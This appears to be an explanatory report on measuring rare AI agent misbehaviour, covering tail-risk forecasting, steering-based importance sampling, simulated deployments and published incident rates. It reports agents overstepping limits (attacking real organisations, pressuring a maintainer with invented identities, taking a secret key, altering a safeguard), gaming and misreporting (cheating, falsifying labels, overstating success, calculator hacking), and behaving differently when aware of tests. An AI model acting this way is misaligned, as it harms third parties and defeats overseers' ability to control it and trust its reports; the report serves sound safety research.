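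They tried training for predictability on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to keep a password secret from users. Some of the users' prompts contained rare but highly effective attacks. The error in forecasting the worst prompt fell about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold when they trained the model directly to reduce leaks. Both kinds of training made leaks about equally unlikely, but training for predictability changed the model's other behaviour far less. In the grid task, both improved the forecast by a factor of 14 or 15, but training for predictability did better after a further statistical correction.

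The training pools in the password game already contained the rare attacks. The final evaluation used new passwords but the same type of attack, so it doesn't show that the method would help with a kind of failure nobody had thought of. A developer who knows which inputs are dangerous can more simply test many of them. Three hundred impossible tasks would be enough to estimate the 10 per cent faking rate to within a few percentage points. If one task in 100,000 is impossible, according to usage records, multiplying the two rates gives a faking rate of about one in a million runs. This works for any failure that is common in a known circumstance.

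Real tails may also be less regular than the method assumes. Schwarzer and Niekum measured properties such as the length and toxicity of replies in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The shape of the tail varied greatly with the measure and the size of the test set.

### Making a rare output common

The forecasts above need an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring one by repeated sampling can be very expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost. Instead of waiting for the model to produce a rare output, the tester samples from an altered model that produces it often, and then corrects for the alteration by weighting each output by

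(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

Suppose the original model fails once in a million outputs and the altered one fails once in ten. A thousand outputs from the altered model contain about a hundred failures. If each failure is 100,000 times less likely under the original model, its weight is 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the thousand outputs gives the original model's failure rate of one in a million.

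Angell and colleagues used this technique to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given request. They first showed that trying each request only once can miss many harmful answers. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When it always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

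The researchers created the altered model using activation steering. They calculated how the model's average internal activity differed between safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of that difference as the model wrote. Too much steering produces harmful answers that the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the estimates erratic. The researchers therefore blended the steered model with the original, or steered only the beginning of an answer, and searched automatically for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, on small sets of leading but harmless questions.

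Estimates that need less computation made it possible to see how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent with the worst rewording. The lower figure is far too small to check with the 10,000 ordinary samples per request that the researchers used for comparison. They did confirm by ordinary sampling that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly.

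This sensitivity makes it hard to forecast what determined attackers will achieve. An attacker tries many wordings, keeps the ones that work and can pass them on, so the inputs no longer resemble any sample drawn beforehand. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their own forecasts have this limit.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent. But the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and both consisted of rewordings of the same requests, so this was a much easier test than extrapolating to a real deployment. The method also needs access to the model's weights and depends on a fallible model to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

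Steering requires examples of the bad behaviour, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is rare enough. Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by altering the model's weights step by step, guided by a separate signal. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, the signal could reward the delete command, which every such failure requires. Their experiments used simpler events, mostly the appearance of a particular token in up to 50 tokens of text, because their true probabilities can be computed precisely from the model's next-token probabilities. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. With GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of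 about 16 of the true probability in 95 per cent of repeated attempts.

Importance sampling can also give a wrong answer without warning. Suppose an agent can destroy a database in two ways, one with a probability of 1 in ten million and the other 9 in ten million. If the altered model makes only the first way common, most samples will contain no example of the second. The estimate will usually be 1 in ten million, a tenth of the true figure, and the weights will look steady. Yang and colleagues say that their own checks cannot certify that the altered model covers paths nobody has observed.

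### Approaching the tail in steps

Another approach is to move towards extreme outputs gradually. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this with a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, would write something extremely hard to read, as measured by a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. They also estimated how often the model would write text that it assigned an unusually high or low probability.

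The program starts with one completion of a fixed opening sentence. It cuts the text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and decides at random whether to keep the new version, favouring versions that score higher on the measure. This preference grows stronger in stages, which pushes the samples further into the tail. A final calculation combines the stages and corrects for the preference, as the weights do in ordinary importance sampling.

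Dorman and colleagues compared this stepwise method with plain sampling, using about 400 million tokens for each. The 4.2 million completions from plain sampling included few or none in the extreme ranges. The stepwise method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower, with narrower margins of error. Some tail estimates could still change by about their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so those estimates are reliable only to within about a factor of ten. Many of the extreme texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this nonsense a high probability although nothing like it appeared in its training stories.

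Unlike steering, the basic method needs only a model's outputs, so outsiders could in principle apply it to a commercial model. Its main weakness is that it needs a measure that rises gradually as the model approaches the failure. Readability rises gradually, but a database is either deleted or not. Dorman and colleagues say that for all-or-nothing events, someone would have to construct a smoother substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none.

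In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability of very long replies in stages. They find the prompts that produce the longest replies, generate variations of them, and again keep those with the longest replies. They then multiply the fractions kept in each round to get the probability. If each round keeps the top tenth, six rounds reach one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated the probability of excessively long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are strings of tokens picked by a random procedure with the help of another model, and the probabilities depend on that procedure. Eshra and colleagues say explicitly that these probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

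### Do the tests resemble real use?

Even a precise estimate applies only to the mix of inputs used to produce it. The most direct way to get a realistic mix is to use real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts the replies that contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

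The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the types of content where the two methods could be compared, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, and tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates had barely changed.

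The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the scoring used in training. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. This is a problem for forecasts about agents, which depend on tools far more than chatbots do. However, they report promising results from simulating tools, even for OpenAI's internal agents.

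The rule of three still limits what testing can detect when the inputs are realistic. The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, or 3 in 100,000, which is also the limit that the rule gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. A fault that occurs once in a million replies would be well below that threshold.

Real conversations do help with another problem, evaluation awareness. Models sometimes infer that they are in a test and behave differently, so the test runs are no longer a fair sample of the runs that matter. This can undermine any estimate of a failure rate, including the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs then provide evidence about its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation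 rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, a clean result would set no limit.

Williams and colleagues found that models showed far less evaluation awareness in simulated deployments than in traditional tests, and about as much as in real use. This is encouraging, although a model might recognise a test without showing it in its text. Evaluation awareness may also be harder to avoid with agents. A replayed conversation is real up to the last message, but an agent that works for hours in a simulated company has many more chances to notice something artificial, such as a server that always responds instantly or a colleague who never replies.

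### From single answers to long runs

Almost all of these results concern single answers, often short ones. An agent's run may include hundreds of commands and tens of thousands of tokens, which makes importance sampling much harder because the weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token. If an altered model gives each token of a particular failure 1 per cent too little probability, the weight is off by a factor of about 1.6 after 50 tokens. After 10,000 tokens the factor has more than 40 digits, and the estimate is worthless. Altering the model only at the few points where a bad decision could be made would keep the product manageable, but the tester would have to know where those points are.

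Stepwise methods have a different problem. Rewriting the end of a story is easy, but a tester who wants to restart an agent's run from the middle has to restore every file, account and server to its state at that moment. This is feasible in a sealed test environment but often impossible once the agent has sent an email or changed an outside system. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to several rounds of conversation with a simulated user, but they have not tested it. Some researchers hope to avoid sampling by estimating the rate of rare behaviour from a model's internals.

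To estimate how often an agent will fail, a developer today has to rely mostly on ordinary runs and on tests of circumstances already known to be risky. With 100,000 realistic runs, these methods can measure the rate of a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs to within about 10 per cent. They can also catch a much rarer failure if it is common in some circumstance the developer thought to include. But they will most likely miss a failure that happens once in a million runs, in circumstances nobody has identified.

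## How often do AI agents misbehave in tests and in use?

Published rates of misbehaviour come from three settings. In a provoked test, researchers put an agent in a situation designed to elicit misbehaviour. In an ordinary evaluation, they measure something else, usually skill, and count any misbehaviour they see. In real use, customers or employees give the agent their own work. Even for the same model, the rate in one setting can be hundreds of times higher than in another.

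### Ordinary evaluations

The clearest counts come from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, counted how often agents in its tests tried to cheat without being prompted, by going outside the scope of the task or breaking its rules to reach the goal. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The rates for the other four models ranged from 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

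Some of these attempts were fairly mild, such as searching the internet for a solution, while others were attacks on systems other than the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the percentages as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. Cheating of this kind is not rare. At a rate of 7.8 per cent, thirty runs would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one attempt.

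Actions against real targets are more serious. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hard cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

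Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar events and found some. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In four of those six, it attacked the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

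Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found that its search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from training and many kinds of test. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic reports finding no further cases of similar severity.

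The total was now seven runs. Divided by 9.2 million, that is about one in 1.3 million, and divided by 481 million, it is about one in 69 million. The second rate is far lower only because it includes hundreds of millions more transcripts. Claude presumably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of those, so the lower rate is a poor guide to how often it attacks when it can.

### Provoked tests

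Developers publish the results of many provoked tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a second model refused to let the agent carry out an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the software itself, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, though mostly with little at stake.

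For another test, OpenAI deliberately chose extremely hard hacking problems and included a vulnerable server that was outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra left it alone. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses on its released models.

Workplace tests come closer to what customers do. OpenAI gave the models ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in email, sales and project-management software. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of runs, compared with 3.4 per cent for Astra. When the models also had the written policy on when to ask for confirmation, which is included by default for users, the rates fell to 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra.

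Apollo Research, one of two outside groups that contributed results to the same card, tests models for deception. It gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo cautioned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra mentioned being in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned.

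AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It could not reach any real systems and often considered that it might be in a simulation, so AISI does not know how well the result applies to real systems. In September, AISI reported that Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had done better than Sol on most of OpenAI's own tests, so a model that does better on most tests can still be more dangerous in some circumstances.

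### Real use

Another result in OpenAI's card comes closest to a rate from everyday work. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each produced a new final turn while another model simulated the tools, as in the simulated deployments that Williams and colleagues describe. An automatic monitor then graded the misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

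Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73, and neither received any at level 4. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that would have stopped it from releasing unreviewed code. Astra received a level 3 flag in about one task in 1,600. Milder flags, for behaviour such as overstating success, occurred in 13.62 per cent of tasks, more than 200 times as often.

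Each of these tasks covers only one turn of the agent's work, so the rate for a complete run could be higher. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about the risk of using Astra inside the company.

We have much less evidence from actual use. Williams and colleagues' figure of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies comes from real ChatGPT traffic, but it covers single replies and a harmless kind of cheating. Neither that figure nor Anthropic's one blocked decision in 47,000 measures the rate of serious misbehaviour per run among customers' agents.

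Such a rate would be valuable because testing can miss behaviours that appear in use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours appeared only later, while the company was monitoring internal use of the model.

### The rates side by side

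The 95% intervals in the table come from the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. They show how far chance alone could have moved each rate if the runs were independent.

| Setting | Measured by | What counted as misbehaviour | Runs | Events | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation | AISI, as reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.4 tried to cheat | 475 | 67 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
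| Ordinary evaluation | AISI | Any of seven models acted against real people or organisations | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14% |
| Ordinary evaluation | AISI | The same, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| Ordinary evaluation | AISI | The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| Ordinary evaluation | Anthropic | Claude broke into a real organisation's systems | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | 0.002–0.009% |
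| Provoked test | AISI, in OpenAI's card | Astra attacked outside targets in simulation | 499 | 60 | 12% | 9.5–15% |
| Provoked test | AISI, in OpenAI's card | The same, with internet use more explicitly forbidden | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.4% |
| Provoked test | Apollo, in OpenAI's card | Sol falsified data labels | 100 | 36 | 36% | 27–46% |
| Provoked test | Apollo, in OpenAI's card | Astra falsified data labels | 10,000 | 17 | 0.17% | 0.11–0.27% |
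| Simulated use | OpenAI | Sol received a flag at level 3 or above | 54,218 tasks | 73 | 0.135% | 0.11–0.17% |
| Simulated use | OpenAI | Astra received a flag at level 3 or above | 54,218 tasks | 34 | 0.063% | 0.045–0.088% |
| Real use | Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 gamed a training score (calculator hacking) | – | – | 0.035% of replies | – |

Some of the intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. In AISI's July test, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise, with the same misleading company name.

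### Rare overall but common in one circumstance

The highest rate in the table is more than 8,000 times the lowest. Different models and definitions account for part of the gap, but the circumstances the agents were in probably matter a great deal too. If an agent misbehaves only in a particular circumstance, its per-run rate is the share of runs in which that circumstance arises, multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour in those runs.

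Suppose one task in 10,000 is broken, so that nobody could complete it as specified, and an agent cheats on one broken task in ten but never on other tasks. It then cheats on one run in 100,000. An operator who runs 1,000 ordinary tasks should expect 0.01 cheats and will almost certainly see none. If a faulty update then breaks a whole batch of 1,000 tasks, the operator should expect about 100 cheats in that batch, as many as in ten million ordinary runs. The per-run rate was correct for the usual mix of tasks but 10,000 times too low for this batch.

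The same multiplication can make an agent look better than it is. If the operator fixes half of the broken tasks, the rate of cheating per run halves, even though the agent is just as likely to cheat on the remaining broken tasks.

Anthropic's incidents seem to follow this pattern. To study them, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The rate of one in 23,500 may therefore be low more because such situations were rare than because the models showed restraint. The comparison is loose, since only one of the six runs involved Mythos 5. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

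AISI's July test also included broken tasks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. Incomplete instructions may also have contributed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and some systems that were not, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do with their open internet access.

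A few words in the instructions can greatly change the conditional rate. When AISI more explicitly ruled out internet use in its simulated exercise, Astra's rate of attack fell from 12 to 0.4 per cent. In Apollo's task, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm such labels would do. By the rule of three, its rate with that explanation was probably below 0.015 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent without it.

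An agent's behaviour also depends on what has already happened in the run. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. If the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of attempts. If the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A tester who checks whether an agent obeys a fresh instruction may therefore overestimate how well it will obey the same instruction later in a long run.

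The same model can behave differently each time it is run in the same situation. During one of the real incidents, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from an earlier point in that transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original run alone would have made the model seem better behaved than it usually was in that situation.

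### What the rates cannot show

Multiplying one of these rates by the number of runs in a deployment would usually give a meaningless answer. AISI's 8.2 per cent would give 82,000 runs with unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in a million customer runs, but most customers do not ask an agent to hack anything, and released models normally have their filters on. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

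Definitions of misbehaviour also differ. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity runs and was flagged for serious misbehaviour in 0.135 per cent of OpenAI's simulated tasks. The first rate is more than 90 times the second. AISI counted any breach of the rules over a whole run, including looking up an answer, while OpenAI counted only serious misbehaviour in a final turn. The tasks were also different, and nobody can tell from the two figures how much each difference contributed to the gap.

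Operators don't closely review most runs, and an unchecked run can't be counted as clean. If an operator checks a random sample of 10,000 runs out of a million and finds two serious failures, a fair estimate is 200 failures in total. If the operator instead checked the most suspicious runs, the total could be not much more than two. It could also be far higher than 200 if the reviewers are easily fooled.

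Reviewers miss some misbehaviour. AISI learned of its incident from an alert about unusual data transfers, because it was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its past transcripts and found that models had successfully cheated on coding and cybersecurity tests. Asking the agents is not a reliable alternative, since the models in AISI's study of cheating described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

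Developers also choose which tests to run, where to set the threshold for a serious event and what to publish. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old transcripts, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A developer with no published incidents may therefore have searched less thoroughly. Even when a developer discloses incidents, its account can understate the model's misbehaviour. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, and said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

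## When does the worst run decide the outcome, and when does the average?

A rate of misbehaviour measures how often agents go wrong, but not how much harm they do. One bad run in a thousand may be a nuisance in one deployment and ruinous in another, because the actions of many agents can combine in different ways to produce an outcome.

Economists have studied this problem for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they contributed. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer examined goods that depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the extra height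 of the other dykes protects nobody.

### Four ways that conduct can combine

- Sum: H = h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n, where h_i is the harm that agent i does and n is the number of agents. If each of a thousand shopping agents buys for a different customer, the total loss is the sum of the customers' losses. Dividing by n gives the average, so anyone who knows the average also knows the total.
- Weakest link: S = min(s_1, …, s_n), where s_i is how well agent i does its part. If a hundred agents know the same password, it is only as safe as the least careful of them keeps it. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier paper, gives the same formula for public goods.
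- Best shot: B = max(b_1, …, b_n), where b_i is what agent i achieves. If a hundred agents search a program for the same security hole, one success is enough.
- Threshold: H = D if at least k agents deviate, and H = 0 otherwise, where D is the damage. If a payment needs the approval of three agents, a fraudulent one needs three deviants. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, gives the example of a tsunami warning system, which benefits nobody until contributions pass a certain amount.

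"Weakest link" and "best shot" often describe the same situation from opposite sides. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyse a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their best. Likewise, if a thousand agents can all damage one system, the system is only as safe as the least safe agent, and the most harmful agent sets the level of harm. This is a worst-run outcome, meaning that the most harmful run determines the result whatever the others do.

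The rules also differ in what happens as the group grows. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) applies the first three to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. If effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable when the weakest link decides. Part of this reasoning applies to AI agents, though they may not decide how much effort to make as people do. The worst of a thousand agents will usually be worse than the worst of ten, while the average stays about the same.

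### One deviant in a thousand

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents and one of them misbehaves. In one case, each agent writes replies to customers, and the misbehaving agent sends one false reply that costs $50 to correct. In another, each agent holds a key that lets it delete the same database, and the misbehaving agent deletes it, which costs the company $20 million.

| Rule | Customer replies | Keys to one database |
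|---|---|---|
| Sum | $50, or 5 cents per agent | $20 million, or $20,000 per agent |
| Weakest link | Does not apply, since the other 999 replies are as good as before | The database is gone, although 999 agents left it alone |
| Best shot (the worst agent's harm) | $50 | $20 million |
| Threshold | Nothing, if harm begins only when complaints overwhelm the help desk | Nothing if deletion takes two keys, $20 million if it takes one |

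The sum and the maximum are equal here only because there is a single deviant. If ten agents send false replies, the cost is $500, and training that halves the number of deviants also halves the cost. But if ten agents try to delete the database, the company still loses $20 million, the same as if five tried. The risk to the database therefore depends on the chance that no agent deviates.

Requiring two keys can greatly reduce the risk. If n independent agents each have a chance p of deviating, the chance that at least k of them deviate is about (np)^k / k! when np is small, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If each of the thousand agents makes one run with a one-in-a-million chance of deviating, the chance of losing the database is about one in 1,000 with one key and one in two million with two.

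Copies of one model may share a flaw, which would remove much of this benefit. In the earlier example, where a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of being present, the average rate is also one in a million. But the chance that two or more of the thousand agents deviate is about one in 21,000, nearly a hundred times the chance for independent agents. That chance would be higher still if one agent could persuade another to use its key.

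### When there is time to correct mistakes

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Agents must also be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control of resources from people.

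Christiano argues that good average performance is enough under these conditions. Developers do not have to anticipate every difficult input, because they can train the model on the decisions that actually come up. When users start giving it a new kind of task, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects this. Each bad decision does little harm, so the total harm during this learning period is also small.

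He states the goal as a limit on how far the system falls short of one that behaves as intended throughout. Apart from a constant factor, the total shortfall should be at most

ρ × L × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, L is the delay before the model can learn from a decision, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a mistake costs at most $1 and the delay is 1,000 decisions. Taking the constant as one, the limit is $10 million over 100 million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over ten billion decisions it is $100 million, or 1 cent per decision. The total keeps growing, but the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

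For the database, ρ is $20 million and ρ × L is $20 billion, so the limit is far too high to be useful. Christiano acknowledges that the formula is meaningful only if the damage a system could do before retraining is small compared with everything at stake.

Even in low-stakes settings, the argument has gaps. Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind when the training problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no false low points where learning can get stuck. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect a similar result. Retraining also requires a person or an automatic measure to identify bad decisions. Christiano warns that if people cannot understand what the agents are doing, a situation could deteriorate through many small steps, none of which looks alarming.

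Christiano calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he does not quite know how to formulate it. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can be irreversible, so data about it arrives too late to prevent the harm. The failure could even disable the system meant to correct it. The model would have to act well the first time it received a dangerous input, even one that nobody had thought to include in its training.

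### When any one agent can act

One run can decide the outcome even when the agent is neither malicious nor careless. In 1859, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one person's favourable judgement was enough. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens.

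Their model assumes that N agents all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action whose true value V is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for the chance of at least one incident in many runs, except that p is now the chance of an honest misjudgement.

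Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will then mistake a harmful action with a true value of −1 for a good one about 16 per cent of the time. The table shows the chance that at least one agent in the group acts.

| Number of agents | True value −1 | True value −3 | True value −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
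| 10 | 82% | 1.3% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 74% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 25% |

With four agents, the chance that at least one takes the mildly harmful action is about 50 per cent. A small group is unlikely to include an agent that takes a very harmful action, but a large group could well include one. The figures on the right depend heavily on the assumption that misjudgements follow a bell curve, and real agents may make large misjudgements more often than the curve implies.

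The model also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but copies of one AI model looking at the same evidence would make correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.9, close to what Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for estimates by copies of one AI model, the chance that at least one agent takes the action with value −1 would be about 30 per cent for ten agents and 51 per cent for a thousand. The curse is therefore weaker among copies that see the same evidence. It is stronger when the copies work from different files and messages, because each copy's errors then depend partly on what it has read.

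An agent that behaves sensibly alone can therefore be too bold in a group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each agent should be when harmful and beneficial actions are equally common. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A majority vote also helps, since it replaces the most optimistic judgement with the middle one. If five independent agents vote on the action with value −1, the chance of going ahead falls from 58 to about 3 per cent.

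*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action is a problem, noting that Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether more conformity would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents, since some boldness would be an improvement if developers have already trained them to ask permission far too often.

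The analysis also leaves out agents whose aims conflict with those of the people they work for. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that, among several highly capable AI agents, a single one with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole system. This is a conjecture, and the paper's formal results cover only one AI agent facing one human authority.

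### When any one agent can prevent harm

Large numbers help when any one agent can report a problem, stop an action or repair the damage. Protection is then a "best shot", meaning that it depends on the most successful agent rather than the average one. Suppose a deviant run leaves traces that other agents see, and each of them independently has a 5 per cent chance of recognising and reporting the problem. With twenty observers, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent. With a hundred, it is over 99 per cent, so the deployment would be well protected even though each observer would usually miss the problem.

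In AISI's July test, one software maintainer's refusal was enough to keep an agent's malicious code out. But the internal Anthropic model that stopped its own attack on a real target did not protect anyone from the other runs. A conscientious instance helps only if it can see what the others are doing and can either intervene or alert someone who can, before the damage is permanent. Reporting a deleted database is useful if there is a backup, but a report may come too late if a password has leaked.

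Shared flaws limit this protection as well. Suppose copies of one model each have a 5 per cent chance of recognising a problem because they all recognise the same one kind in twenty and always miss the rest. A hundred copies would then catch no more problems than one would. Using observers with different information, or including a few humans, would make their chances of recognising a problem more independent.

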